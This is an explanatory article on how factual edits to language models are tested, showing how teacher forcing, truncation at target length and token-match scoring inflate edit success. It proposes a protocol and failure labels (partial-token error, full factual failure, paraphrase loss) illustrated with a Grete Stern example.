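# Failure types in factual edits of language models: partly right answers, wrong answers and edits lost under paraphrase

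## What a factual edit changes and how it is tested

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Training stores many facts in its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. Some of these facts are wrong from the start, and others go out of date. Retraining the whole model is expensive, and training it further on one correction tends to damage other answers. A factual edit is a cheaper, deliberate change to the trained model, meant to replace its answer about one fact and leave the rest alone. Researchers also call this knowledge editing or model editing.

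*Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) gives an early formal definition of the task. The editor is given a model f with weights θ, a question x, the old answer y and the target answer a. It must find new weights θ′ under which f ranks a above y for x, while every prediction that does not depend on the revised fact stays the same. In the paper's example, a model gives "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia, and the edit must change this answer to "Windhoek". The answers to other wordings of the question should change too, because they also depend on the revised fact, even though the editor receives only one wording.

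### Replacing the object of a fact

Researchers who study model editing write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. An edit keeps s and r and replaces o with a new object, o*. The example used from here on is an entry from *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Its subject is the photographer Grete Stern, its relation is marriage and its new object, which is the target answer, is Horacio Coppola. The edit uses the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?" (the original wording). The entry also includes a paraphrase, "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?", and an unrelated question about a clock tower in London. Yang and colleagues scored their edits only on questions that the unedited model had got wrong, so the old answer here would be something other than Coppola.

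A triple has a direction. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, note that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. Editing the model's answer about Stern's husband therefore may or may not change its answer about Coppola's wife.

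The new object in a factual edit does not have to be true. Many experiments insert falsehoods on purpose, because a model may already assign a fair probability to a true correction before the edit, which leaves little to change. A false object usually starts with a low probability, so inserting it is a harder test.

### Tokens and generation

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words that it treats as single units. Common short words often take one token and rarer ones take several. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, show "trance" splitting into "tr" and "ance". The name "Horacio Coppola" takes at least two tokens in practice and probably more, depending on how the model splits text.

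Most language models write from left to right. At each step the model turns all the text so far into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one of them (greedy decoding picks the most probable), the chosen token joins the text, and the next step begins. This is free generation, the way a model works in ordinary use. For a prompt p and a target of N tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

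$$P(t_1, \dots, t_N \mid p) = P(t_1 \mid p)\; P(t_2 \mid p, t_1) \cdots P(t_N \mid p, t_1, \dots, t_{N-1})$$

An edit has to make the model produce every token of the new answer correctly and then stop in the right place. If the model gives each of four target tokens a probability of 0.9, the complete answer has a probability of only about 0.66. If it gets "Horacio" right but the next token wrong, it continues from that mistake and may name a different Horacio.

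Masked diffusion models, a newer kind of model, start from a row of blank positions and fill them in over several steps, often filling the position with the most confident prediction first. Their half-finished answers can have gaps anywhere, which matters for edits with long targets.

### Four families of editing method

Yang and colleagues sort the methods into four families, by what they change and how they work out the change.

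Fine-tuning is ordinary training on the new fact, usually with limits on how much may change. FT-L trains the feed-forward part of a single layer and caps the size of the change to each weight. According to *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024), FT-L is flawed because it raises the probability of all the target's tokens in the model's prediction at one position, the last token. With the Stern edit, "Horacio" and "Coppola" would compete for probability at that position. FT-M trains the same layer but raises the probability of each target token at its own position, as normal training does. On the ZsRE questions (a dataset described below), Zhang and colleagues measured an edit success of 54% for FT-L and almost 100% for FT-M with Llama-2-7b-chat.

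Trained editors use a second network, a hypernetwork, which learns in advance how to make edits. The best known is MEND, from *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021). Given a question and its target, MEND first computes the gradient, the direction in which fine-tuning would push the weights. The hypernetwork then transforms this gradient, and MEND applies the result to the model in one step. Transforming the full gradient would be impractical because it is as large as the weight matrices. For a single example, however, a layer's gradient is the product of one column vector and one row vector, so the hypernetwork only has to handle those two vectors. *PropMEND* (2025), which builds on MEND, describes the training data as a set of edits, each with its question and answer, a further input, and a "locality" input for checking that other answers do not change. The hypernetwork learns to edit the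 original weights, and Yang and colleagues suggest that this is why MEND scored zero when they made 1,000 edits one after another.

Locate-then-edit methods first try to locate a fact in the network. A transformer, the usual design of a language model, is a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. Meng, Bau and colleagues added noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", so that the model no longer gave the answer "Seattle". They then restored single internal states to see which brought the answer back. Over 1,000 statements in the model GPT-2 XL, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of that effect came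 from the feed-forward parts of the middle layers.

They then treated one such feed-forward layer as a memory. Its second weight matrix, W, receives a vector k, the key, and returns a vector v, the value: Wk = v. The key comes from the last token of the subject, which in the example is the last token of "Stern". The value carries what the model goes on to recall about her. An edit adds a change Δ to the matrix so that the old key fetches a new value:

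$$(W + \Delta)\,k = v^*$$

To find v*, the editor leaves the weights alone and searches for a vector that makes the model produce "Horacio Coppola" after the original wording when it stands in for the layer's output at that token. The method of Meng, Bau and colleagues, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), then computes the change directly:

$$\Delta = \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

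Multiplying ROME's weight update by k cancels the fraction and leaves v* − Wk, the difference between the new value and the old one. The update uses the matrix C, which summarises the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, to limit the disturbance to other memories. ROME averages the key over 50 random openings placed before the subject so that the edit does not depend on one context, but a reworded question can still produce a key some distance from the stored one.

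*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, which extends ROME to thousands of facts at once. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J) and solves for all the new keys and values together with the old ones, by least squares. The equation above then holds only approximately, because the solution must balance each new fact against the others and against what the layer already stored. Even so, after 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT gave the target on 96.7% of the original wordings, compared with 21.0% for ROME applied one fact at a time.

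*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a safeguard to the same calculation. It collects the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix K₀ and multiplies the change Δ by a projection P chosen so that ΔPK₀ = 0. The edited matrix then returns the same output for those keys as before. In practice the protection is approximate, because hardly any direction is completely unused and the method treats nearly unused ones as unused. In a run of 2,000 edits on Llama-3, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on the original wordings of the CounterFact dataset, while MEMIT scored 65.7%.

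It is unclear how literally to take the comparison to a memory. Fang and colleagues describe the key as encoding the subject and relation together, while Park and Jo describe it as encoding only the subject. The layers that matter most for recall are also not necessarily the best ones to edit. Park and Jo compared each layer's importance for recall with how well editing it worked in two masked diffusion models, and found a rank correlation of 0.98 in one and only 0.33 in the other.

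The last family of methods leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a separate memory. GRACE keeps a codebook of edits. When an input matches an entry, GRACE replaces the model's internal state with the one stored in the codebook. Otherwise the model runs as before. WISE stores edited facts in a "side" memory and uses a router to send each question to either the side memory or the main one. Both methods depend on recognising which questions concern the edited fact.

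### Reliability, generalization and locality

Three tests have become standard. Reliability measures whether the edited model gives the target answer to the original wording of the question. For example, it should answer "To whom was Grete Stern married?" with "Horacio Coppola". Generalization measures whether it gives the same answer to paraphrases, such as "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?". Locality measures whether answers to unrelated questions are unchanged. In the Stern entry, the unrelated question is "When was the clock tower built in London?", and the answer should still be "1859".

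Some papers call reliability "efficacy" and locality "specificity". Zhang and colleagues combine reliability and generalization into one figure, "edit success", but a reader who wants to know whether edits survive rewording needs the two results separately. Zhang and colleagues also test portability, which is whether the model can reason from the new fact.

An edit can do very well on one test and badly on another. Meng, Bau and colleagues edited GPT-J with several methods and tested it on 2,000 CounterFact records. For locality they asked about near neighbours, subjects that share the relation and the old object with the edited one. The scores are percentages:

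| Method | Original wording | Paraphrases | Neighbours unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on changes | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Plain fine-tuning scores almost perfectly on the edited prompt and its paraphrases, but it also replaces the old object with the new one for nearly all the neighbours. Adding the cap protects the neighbours, but the edit then fails on half of the paraphrases. ROME does well on all three tests, though the scoring is lenient because an edit passes if the new object is more probable than the old one, even if the model wouldn't write it. Scores depend heavily on choices like this, and on whether the tester lets the model generate freely or uses teacher forcing, which gives it the correct earlier tokens.

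Locality scores need careful reading because papers measure them differently. Some count how often the edited model answers unrelated questions correctly, while others count how often it repeats its own earlier answer. On ZsRE, GPT-2 XL got only 24.2% of the unrelated questions right both before and after ROME edits, so the low score reflects no measurable harm from editing. It is also weak evidence of safety, since Meng, Bau and colleagues found that randomly chosen facts rarely reveal damage, which tends to affect related subjects. A question about another photographer's husband would therefore be a stronger test than the one about the London clock tower.

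### The datasets

Four collections of facts recur in this work, and the length of their targets decides which failures they can show.

ZsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction) is a set of questions about a subject and a relation. The version that Meng, Bau and colleagues used has 10,000 records, each with a statement, one paraphrase and one unrelated fact. Most of its answers are names and short phrases, commonly a few tokens long.

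QAEdit, the source of the Stern example, contains 19,249 questions that Yang and colleagues took from three established question-answering datasets. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases. The targets are names, dates and similar answers, such as "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and "April 1st".

CounterFact has 21,919 records with false targets, most with two paraphrases and about ten neighbour questions. Park and Jo found that about 98% of the targets are a single token with the Llama-3 tokenizer. This makes partial-token errors, in which only some of the target's tokens are in place, almost impossible. A good result on CounterFact is therefore almost no evidence that a method can produce a full name.

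KAMEL fills that gap. It was built to test what models can recall from Wikidata, a public database of facts. About 84% of its answers have two or more tokens, and about 41% have at least four. Park and Jo adapted it for editing by giving each fact a false target from the same relation with the same number of tokens, and by writing one paraphrase per relation. They then drew 200 facts for each answer length from one to four tokens, which makes it possible to isolate the effect of length on an edit.

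## Collecting answers so that failures show

Anyone who tests an edit chooses which prompt to give the model, how the model produces its answer, where the answer ends, and how to grade it. Each choice can make a failed edit look like a success. Yang and colleagues compared two sets of choices, one common in research on editing and one closer to ordinary question answering.

In the usual test, the prompt is the bare question from the edit. The model predicts each token under teacher forcing, which means the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens at every position, so the output is exactly as long as the target answer. The grade is the token-match score, the share of positions where the model's token matches the target's. In the realistic test, a short instruction precedes the question, and the model generates freely until it reaches a full stop, a line break or an end-of-text marker. A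 second language model (GPT-4o-mini) then judges the answer right or wrong.

Average reliability is about 96% in the usual test. In the realistic test, six editing methods averaged 38.5% on QAEdit with Llama-2-7b-chat. Every edit started from a fresh copy of the model, so interference between edits can't explain the gap. The new dataset doesn't explain it either, because when Yang and colleagues switched tests, average reliability across three models also dropped from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact. The drop was probably smallest on CounterFact because nearly all its targets are a single token.

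The usual test is also misleading about which methods work. On QAEdit with Llama-2-7b-chat, GRACE scored 98.3% on the usual test and 1.2% on the realistic one, while ROME scored 95.5% and 58.5%.

To find out which choices mattered, Yang and colleagues took 3,000 QAEdit questions and the model Llama-3-8b and varied one setting at a time. Their results can be lined up so that each row keeps the changes in the rows above it. The scores are percentages on the original wording:

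| Setting | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 |
| Instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 |
| Free generation | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 |
| Model as judge instead of token match | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 |
| Natural stopping instead of target length | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 |

The table omits GRACE, which fell to 41.2% once an instruction preceded the question. The size of each step depends on the order of the steps. The absolute levels also need some caution, because ROME scored 55.6% here but 69.1% in the realistic test on the full set of questions for this model. Sampling error on 3,000 questions is only about one point, so some other setting probably differed between the two runs.

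### The prompt

Testing only with the original wording hides paraphrase loss completely. The editor has optimised the model's answer to that exact string, so the model can score perfectly on it and still fail on every paraphrase.

The instruction in the realistic test is mild. It reads "Please answer the question:" and is followed by "Q:", the question and an empty "A:". Yet it lowered the scores of the four methods in the table by five to seven points. Yang and colleagues note that such instructions usually improve the answers of the unedited Llama-3-8b, which suggests that the edit is the fragile part. Adding an instruction doesn't change the question's wording, so it can't replace a real paraphrase.

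The tester also has to keep the answers to the original wording and the paraphrase together for each edited fact, because overall scores don't show which edits were lost under paraphrase. In the realistic test on Llama-3-8b, FT-M scored 56.0% on the original wordings and 57.6% on the paraphrases. The same edits may have worked both times, or many may have failed on the paraphrase while a similar number passed only there.

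### Teacher forcing and free generation

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows what teacher forcing does. The question is "Where does Watts Humphrey work?", the old answer is "Illinois Institute of Technology" and the target is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Assume for simplicity that each word is one token, and suppose that the edit has had no effect.

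Under teacher forcing, the tester appends the whole target to the question and runs the model once. At the first position the model's input is only the question, and it predicts "Illinois" instead of "Massachusetts". At the second position its input also includes "Massachusetts", a word it did not predict, and it predicts "Institute". It then predicts "of" and "Technology", because few other words would fit. Three of the four predictions match, so the edit scores 75%. In free generation the same model would write the old answer in full, so the score makes a complete factual failure look like a small partial-token error.

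Liu and colleagues also measured how well a model scores this way on facts it does not know. They asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 ZsRE questions, and a second model checked whether its answers agreed with the dataset. About two thirds did not. The token-match score under teacher forcing hardly depended on whether the model knew the fact. It was 37.6% on the questions where the answers disagreed with the dataset and 40.6% where they agreed.

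A token-match score therefore means little without the unedited model's score, which varies between papers. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) reports that unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 26.0% on ZsRE targets. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 45.7% for the same unedited model on its own selection of ZsRE questions.

Teacher forcing comes from training, where supplying the correct earlier text keeps learning stable. Its main advantage in testing is speed, since one pass covers the whole answer. Gu and colleagues found that an evaluation took 0.05 minutes with teacher forcing and 1.82 minutes with free generation. This saves too little time to justify using teacher forcing in tests.

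In experiments by Yang and colleagues, switching from teacher forcing to free generation on bare questions lowered ROME's score only from 98.5% to 96.7%, but WISE's from 90.8% to 76.5%. With the instruction added, ROME lost 7.9 points and WISE lost 24.6. Weaker edits produce more answers with an early mistake, which teacher forcing corrects. The gap can grow further as edits accumulate. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, Jung, Son and Lim (2026) measured 88.2% for AlphaEdit with teacher forcing and 53.8% with free generation after hundreds of successive ZsRE edits.

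### Where the answer ends

A tester who lets the model generate freely can still miss failures by cutting the answer at the length of the target. *HoReN* (2026), for instance, lets the model generate from its own output but fixes the answer's length at the number of tokens in the target. Nobody using the model would know that number, and the cut removes whatever the model would write next.

What it goes on to write can be bad. Yang and colleagues give three examples of right answers followed by trouble:

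- Asked who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, an edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" three times over.
- Asked for the first lady nominated member of the Rajya Sabha, a model wrote the target, "Mary Kom", and continued with a claim about women boxers at the Olympics.
- Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, a model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The target was "April 1st".

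All three would score 100% after a cut at target length.

The choice of where to end the output made the largest difference of the four. With bare questions and the same judge, letting the model stop naturally instead of cutting its output off at the target's length lowered ROME's score from 95.4% to 47.8% and FT-M's from 100% to 20.2%. With the instruction in place, ROME still fell from 78.3% to 55.6%. Yang and colleagues name teacher forcing and truncation together as the main sources of inflated scores, but in their figures truncation matters much more, at least for the stronger methods. However, teacher forcing always involves truncation, because it produces no output past the end of the target.

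Some of this fall may not be a failure of the edit. Llama-3-8b is a base model, trained to continue text rather than stop after a two-word reply, so it may well run on after a correct answer even to an unedited question. The instruction raised FT-M's score from 20.2% to 52.8% under natural stopping, even though it lowered the score from 100% to 75.1% when answers were cut at target length. The gain probably came from the question-and-answer format, which gives the model a cue about where an answer should end.

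The judge adds to the problem by scoring a correct but repetitive answer the same as a factual error. Its prompt's examples of incorrect answers include the correct answer "Röntgen" repeated several times and an answer that adds an invented third child to Barack Obama's two daughters.

A base model's tendency to keep generating text can't explain everything, because the 38.5% average came from Llama-2-7b-chat, a model built for conversation. The edit may also make the model worse at stopping, since many editing objectives train it on the target's tokens but not on what should follow them.

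A control can separate these explanations. The tester takes questions that the unedited model already answers correctly, applies the same prompt and stopping rule, and counts how often the model keeps writing after the answer. If it does so after 40% of its correct answers, then only a rate above 40% after an edit is evidence against the edit.

Cutting an answer to the target's length can also make a good edit look bad. "Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola" is a right answer, but a grader who saw only its first few tokens, "Grete Stern was married", would mark it as a full factual failure. Stopping at full stops can also cut off right answers, since it would reduce "J. R. R. Tolkien" to "J".

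### Token match and whole answers

Token match is a poor way to grade answers even when the model generates freely, because it compares tokens position by position. If the target is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", the old answer, "Illinois Institute of Technology", matches three of the four words and scores 75%. "The Massachusetts Institute of Technology" is correct but scores zero when cut to four words, because "The" shifts every other word by one place.

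There is also the matter of what a token average implies about whole answers. Let p be the probability that the model gets a token right when the earlier ones are right. If p is the same at every position and errors are independent, the probability that all N tokens are right is

the product of N equal factors,

$$P(\text{all } N \text{ right}) = p^N$$

while the expected token-match score is p, whatever the length. At p = 0.95, about 81% of four-token answers would be complete.

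Errors are not independent, however, and the average alone can't show how they fall. Take a hundred four-token answers with a token-match score of 95%, so that 20 of the 400 tokens are wrong. If each wrong token falls in a different answer, 20 answers contain a mistake and 80 are complete. If the wrong tokens come four to an answer, only five answers are bad and 95 are complete. In general the share of complete answers can lie anywhere in the range

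$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - N(1-p)\bigr) \;\le\; P(\text{all } N \text{ right}) \;\le\; p$$

where p is now the average token score. At a score of 75% on four-token answers, the complete share could be anything from zero to 75%. The Institute of Technology example is the zero.

Teacher forcing tends to spread errors across answers, because the tester corrects each wrong token before the model predicts the next one. In free generation, one wrong token can throw off every token after it, so errors cluster in the same answers. Results from Yang and colleagues are consistent with this. With the instruction and free generation, ROME had a token-match score of 85.1%. If errors were independent, only about 62% of three-token answers would be fully correct, yet the judge passed 78.3% of ROME's answers. For WISE, the corresponding figures are 21% and 48.2%. The comparison is rough, because targets vary in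 length and a judge accepts some rewordings, but the independent-error formula clearly underestimates the share of correct answers here.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes a similar argument about long outputs. It divides an output of n tokens into k key tokens, which carry most of the risk, and n − k others that context makes easy:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

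Here e is the error rate of each kind of token. In "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", the first token is the only key token, and it determines whether the edit succeeds. Averaging over all four positions mostly measures how well the model knows the phrase "Institute of Technology". The same problem arises when an edit inserts a whole passage. According to *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026), later parts of a passage look easier to predict even before the model has learned anything from the edit, because teacher forcing supplies the earlier parts. The general problem is older than model editing. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) showed that an average error per step misses the errors that build up when a model continues from its own text.

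### Comparing probabilities

The older rule, which Meng, Bau and colleagues used to score ROME on CounterFact, passes an edit if the target is more probable than the old answer. It leaves out every other answer the model might give. Suppose that after the Humphrey edit the first token is "Carnegie" with probability 0.40, "Massachusetts" with 0.20 and "Illinois" with 0.15. The edit passes because the target, "Massachusetts", is more probable than the old answer, "Illinois", but the model writes "Carnegie Mellon University", which is a full factual failure.

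Longer answers add another distortion. Liu and colleagues describe two versions of the rule: one multiplies the token probabilities, and the other averages them over the answer. Suppose the edited model gives "Massachusetts" a probability of only 0.01 and each of the next three words 0.99. The product is about 0.0097, while the average per token is about 0.31 (a geometric mean, equivalent to averaging log probabilities). Compared with a one-token old answer with probability 0.25, the target scores far lower under the first version but higher under the second, even though the model would choose "Massachusetts" only once in a hundred tries.

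The probability comparison can pass even when the model's own answer is something else. Liu and colleagues tested it in the opposite direction, on 2,000 CounterFact questions about facts that should stay unchanged, where the dataset's true answer must be more probable than the false one. The unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave an answer that disagreed with the dataset on 49% of the questions, and the comparison passed 81.2% of those.

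Two editors can produce nearly the same gap between the probabilities of the target and the old answer, yet differ widely in how often the model generates the target. Gu and colleagues computed the average difference in log probability between the two answers for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It was 3.41 for AlphaEdit and 3.39 for RLEdit, an editor trained by reinforcement learning, so with either editor the target was typically about thirty times as probable as the old answer. In free generation, exact match was 64.0% for AlphaEdit and 42.9% for RLEdit.

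### Requiring every token

Jeong and colleagues report a stricter version of token match, which counts an answer only if the model predicts every target token correctly under teacher forcing. This version rightly gives no credit for "Illinois Institute of Technology". They applied it to the 77.1% of their ZsRE targets that have more than one token. After 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the ordinary token-match score was 99.85% and the strict score was 99.61%.

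An edit that passes the strict rule will also reproduce the target when the model generates freely from the same prompt with greedy decoding, barring tiny numerical differences. If the model's top prediction is correct at the first position, greedy decoding outputs that token. The input at the second position is then the same as under teacher forcing, so the model makes the same prediction there, and so on to the end of the target.

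But the strict rule covers nothing after the target's last token, where Yang and colleagues found the largest losses. FT-M scored 100% on bare questions under teacher forcing, so every token was right and it would have passed the strict rule too. With natural stopping it scored 20.2%. The strict rule also does not cover decoding that samples from the probabilities, where a target token that is only slightly more probable than the next candidate will often not be chosen. Jeong and colleagues applied the rule only to the original wording. Their main paraphrase scores are still token averages under teacher forcing, which can hide partly right answers.

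A separate test used free generation on 500 CounterFact cases. The model wrote up to 32 tokens, and the output was cut at the first full stop or line break. The remaining text had to match the target exactly, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. The editing method passed on 99.6% of the original wordings and 48.0% of the paraphrases. This is good evidence that the model can write the target unaided and that edits are often lost under paraphrase. It is almost no evidence about answers that get only some of the target's tokens right, because only 1.3% of the targets in the CounterFact set used have more than one token.

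### Exact match and model judges

Exact match on freely generated text avoids partial credit and supplied tokens, but it marks correct answers wrong when they are worded differently. It rejects "MIT" if the target is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", and it rejects a full sentence that contains the target. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the unedited model reproduced the dataset's exact string in only 0.5% of the ZsRE cases where its answer agreed with the dataset, and in 35.7% of such cases on CounterFact.

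A model judge can accept an abbreviation such as "MIT". Yang and colleagues found a moderate difference between the judge's scores and token-match scores when both graded the same text. On bare questions, with freely generated answers cut to the target's length, ROME scored 96.7% by token match and 95.4% by the judge, while MEMIT scored 92.9% and 88.6%. With the instruction, the gap was between five and eleven points for the methods in the table. They also found that the judge agreed with human graders better than exact match did.

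Gu and colleagues, who prefer a multiple-choice test to all of these measures, raise several objections to judges. A judge's verdict depends on how its prompt is worded. Judging is also slow, taking 651 minutes for an evaluation that free generation with exact match completes in under two. That figure assumes one request at a time, though, and they ran a hundred in parallel. Most targets in these datasets have fewer than five tokens, while common evaluation templates let the model write up to 512. They argue that this mismatch in length will bias the judge.

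The study they cite for this is about a different problem, position bias, which is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. So the objection is plausible, but they haven't established it. Their own results do differ between the two graders. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the unedited model scored 18.1% by exact match and 34.0% by the judge, as one would expect if the judge accepts aliases. For RLEdit the order reversed, with 72.5% by exact match and 58.9% by the judge. An entire output that equals the target can hardly be wrong, so the exact-match score was presumably based on a shorter stretch of text than the judge read. The totals alone don't show whether the judge caught real errors further on or marked down harmless rambling.

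A verdict of right or wrong also doesn't record the failure type. The judge prompt that Yang and colleagues used gives the same mark to an answer that names only one of two children ("Malia"), an answer that names both and adds an invented name, and an answer that repeats both names.

### A protocol for collecting answers

The safest approach is to collect the fullest possible output once and make the cuts and judgements afterwards, when they can still be changed.

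1. Run the unedited model first, on every prompt and with every setting that the edited model will face. Its answers give the old answer for each fact and a baseline for each score. Include a set of questions that it already answers correctly, to measure how often it fails to stop.
2. Ask each edited fact in at least three ways: the original wording alone, the original wording in the format that users will see (an instruction, or the chat template of a chat model), and one or more paraphrases in that same format. Store the answers to one fact together.
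3. Let the model generate freely, with none of the target's tokens in the prompt. Greedy decoding makes the results repeatable. If the model will run with sampling in practice, collect several sampled answers as well.
4. Let the model stop by itself, with a generous upper limit of perhaps 100 tokens, and record whether it stopped or hit the limit. Save the whole output. Do not cut at the target's length or at the first full stop.
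5. Mark the part of the output that answers the question, and grade this part separately from the whole. "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" repeated three times then passes on the answer and fails on stopping, while "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" shows up as a right opening with a contradiction after it.
6. Compare the answer part with the target and a list of accepted aliases, written before anyone looks at the results. Send only the remaining cases to a model judge. For the whole output, ask the judge a separate question: whether anything in it contradicts the target. Check a hundred or so verdicts by hand, including some from the longest outputs, since those are where a length bias would appear.
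7. Keep teacher-forced predictions and token probabilities as diagnostic data, position by position. They can show that "Massachusetts" narrowly lost to "Illinois" at the first token, which is useful for finding the cause of a failure, but they should not count towards the number of successful edits.

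## Sorting each answer into a failure type

For each saved output, a grader has to decide how much of the target answer the model gave (all, part or none) and whether it was answering the original wording or a paraphrase. These need separate entries in the record, rather than one scale with "lost under paraphrase" as a further degree of wrongness, because an answer to a paraphrase can itself be partly right or wholly wrong.

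The label depends on how much of the target the output contains. A right answer gives the whole target, or an accepted variant, and nothing that contradicts it. A partial-token error has some of the target's tokens in place but is not the target. A full factual failure has none of the words that distinguish the target from the old answer. Outputs that give the whole target and then contradict it need a separate label, "contradicted answer".

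The procedure for one answer is:

1. Look at the part of the output that answers the question. If it gives the target or a listed variant, check the rest of the output. Label it a contradicted answer if anything there conflicts with the target, and a right answer otherwise.
2. If some of the target is missing, cross out every word of the target that also appears in the old answer, along with words like "the" and "of". If the output has any of the remaining words or tokens in place, label it a partial-token error.
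3. Label anything else a full factual failure.
4. For each failure, note whether it makes a false claim and whether it repeats the old answer.

"In place" means in the same role as in the target, so a surname has to appear as a surname. Park and Jo use a stricter rule that counts positions, which is easier to program but would treat "Coppola" on its own as a complete miss. Graders should compare the visible text of answers rather than their token IDs, because identical answers can have different IDs. *Say Anything but This* (2026) explains that a tokenizer can split the same string in more than one way.

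### Six answers about Grete Stern

Suppose the unedited model answered "Walter Gropius", the architect who founded the Bauhaus, where Stern studied. The target is "Horacio Coppola". The old answer and the six below are invented examples.

| Constructed answer | Target content | Label | False claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Her husband was the photographer Horacio Coppola" | All | Right answer | No |
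| "Horacio" | Part | Partial-token error | No, only incomplete |
| "Horacio Quiroga" | Part | Partial-token error | Yes |
| "Walter Gropius" | None | Full factual failure, old answer kept | Yes |
| "Diego Rivera" | None | Full factual failure, new wrong answer | Yes |
| "Horacio Coppola. Stern's only husband was Walter Gropius." | All | Contradicted answer | Yes |

A grader who stopped reading at the target would pass the last answer. But not every addition contradicts the target. "Horacio Coppola. They later divorced" is a right answer, and the addition is true. "Horacio Coppola, a Chilean painter" misdescribes Coppola, who was an Argentine photographer. It still counts as a right answer because it gives the edited fact correctly, but the grader notes the added error.

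### False or only incomplete

For someone who relies on the answer, a partial-token error is usually as serious as a full factual failure, because changing one part of a name generally makes it refer to somebody else. "Horacio Quiroga" contains half of the target, but a reader would take it to mean that Stern married a Uruguayan short-story writer. The same thing happens within words. Park and Jo give the example of the target "trance", for which an edited model may write "dance". The shared token "ance" suggests that part of the edit worked, but the reader sees a different word.

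An answer is incomplete rather than wrong if the model left out part of the target without replacing it, and the rest can't be mistaken for a different answer. "Horacio" meets both conditions. "Guinea" for "Guinea-Bissau" meets only the first, because Guinea is another country. To check, the grader can ask whether someone who saw the answer but not the target would believe something false. This check treats the target as true, even if the edit inserts a falsehood.

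Published grading schemes draw this line in different places. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions whose answers are graded correct, incorrect or not attempted. Many later schemes build on those grades. The answer "Horacio" would fare as follows under three of them:

- In *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024), an answer that falls short of the reference without contradicting it is "not attempted".
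- The grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026) lists incomplete answers under "incorrect" and keeps "not attempted" for refusals, admissions of ignorance and answers too vague to make a claim.
- *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) has a separate grade for partial answers. It covers accurate, nearly complete answers at the wrong level of detail, including ones with more detail than the reference. "Horacio" might get this grade, if half a name is nearly complete.

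A grader can't tell from a published count of "incorrect" answers how many were partial-token errors and how many were full factual failures, so they have to go back to the answers.

### Pairing the two wordings

Paraphrase loss is a relation between two answers from the same edited model. Write g(q) for the label of the answer to wording q, q₀ for the original wording and q₁ for a paraphrase. The edit shows a paraphrase loss when

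$$g(q_0) = \text{right} \quad \text{and} \quad g(q_1) \neq \text{right}$$

Suppose the model answers "Horacio Coppola" to "To whom was Grete Stern married?" and "Horacio Quiroga" to "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?". The second answer is a partial-token error, and the pair is a paraphrase loss. If the second answer is "Walter Gropius" instead, it is a full factual failure, and the pair is still a paraphrase loss. If the model answers "Horacio Quiroga" to both questions, the pair is not a paraphrase loss, because the edit never worked. An edit tested on five paraphrases gives five pairs, each with its own entry.

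An edited model can also answer the original question wrongly but its paraphrase correctly. In the realistic test that Yang and colleagues ran on Llama-3-8b, GRACE scored 1.8% on the original QAEdit questions and 10.3% on the paraphrases. Each question has one paraphrase, so for at least 8.5% of the edits, the model must have answered only the paraphrase correctly.

GRACE probably didn't cause these successes. If it didn't match a paraphrase to an edit, the unedited model answered. Yang and colleagues had presumably checked that model only on the original wordings, so it may already have been able to answer some of the paraphrases correctly.

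### Comparing with the answer before the edit

The grader should compare each new answer with the unedited model's answer to the same wording. If a full factual failure repeats the old answer, the edit had no visible effect on that wording. If it gives a new wrong answer, the edit changed something but didn't install the target. If the model answered a paraphrase correctly both before and after the edit, that isn't evidence that the edit generalises. If the model was right before the edit and wrong after it, the edit did damage.

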